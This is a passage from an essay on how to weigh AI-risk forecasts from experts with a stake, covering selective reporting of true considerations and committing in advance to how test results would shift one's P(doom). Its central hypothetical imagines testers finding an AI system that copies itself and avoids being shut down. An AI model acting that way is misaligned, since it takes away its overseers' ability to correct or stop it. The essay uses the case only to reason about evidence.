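Elga distinguishes between trusting a person's information and trusting their judgment. His forecaster might have plenty of information but be too drunk to interpret it. Even then, he says, he shouldn't ignore her opinion, but it would be better to look at her charts. An employee of an AI company may similarly have better information than outsiders but also a stake that affects how she weighs it. So besides asking for her percentage, it makes sense to ask what she has seen and why it worries or reassures her.

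An interested expert's reasons can also mislead people, even if each one is true. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and there are ten independent considerations, five that each double the odds of catastrophe and five that each halve them. Together they leave the reader at 50%. If the expert mentions only the five reassuring ones, a reader who trusts that the list is complete will go down to 3%. Someone with the opposite stake who mentions only the five alarming ones would take the reader to 97%. Hearing both would bring the reader back to 50%, so it is worth asking for arguments from people whose interests conflict. The eight-week debate between skeptics and concerned experts suggests that this won't necessarily make the experts agree, but a reader can still learn which considerations each side would have left out.

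Short-term predictions are most useful when the expert also says in advance how the result would change her P(doom). Suppose Lena gives a 20% chance that by 2028 independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. She says that if they do, her P(doom) will rise from 1% to 4%. For her numbers to be consistent, her P(doom) must fall to 0.25% if they don't, because 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%.

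If the testers find such a system and Lena still says 1%, people can ask her what else changed. She might have a good answer, such as a new way of controlling these systems. But if she has none and now says the test was never very realistic, she is treating unwelcome evidence the way the industry toxicologists treated animal tests, and people can notice this without knowing the true probability of catastrophe.

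Lena shouldn't be the only one choosing the questions, since she could pick events she is sure won't happen. Someone with the opposite stake could choose half of the questions and make the same kind of commitment about his own P(doom).
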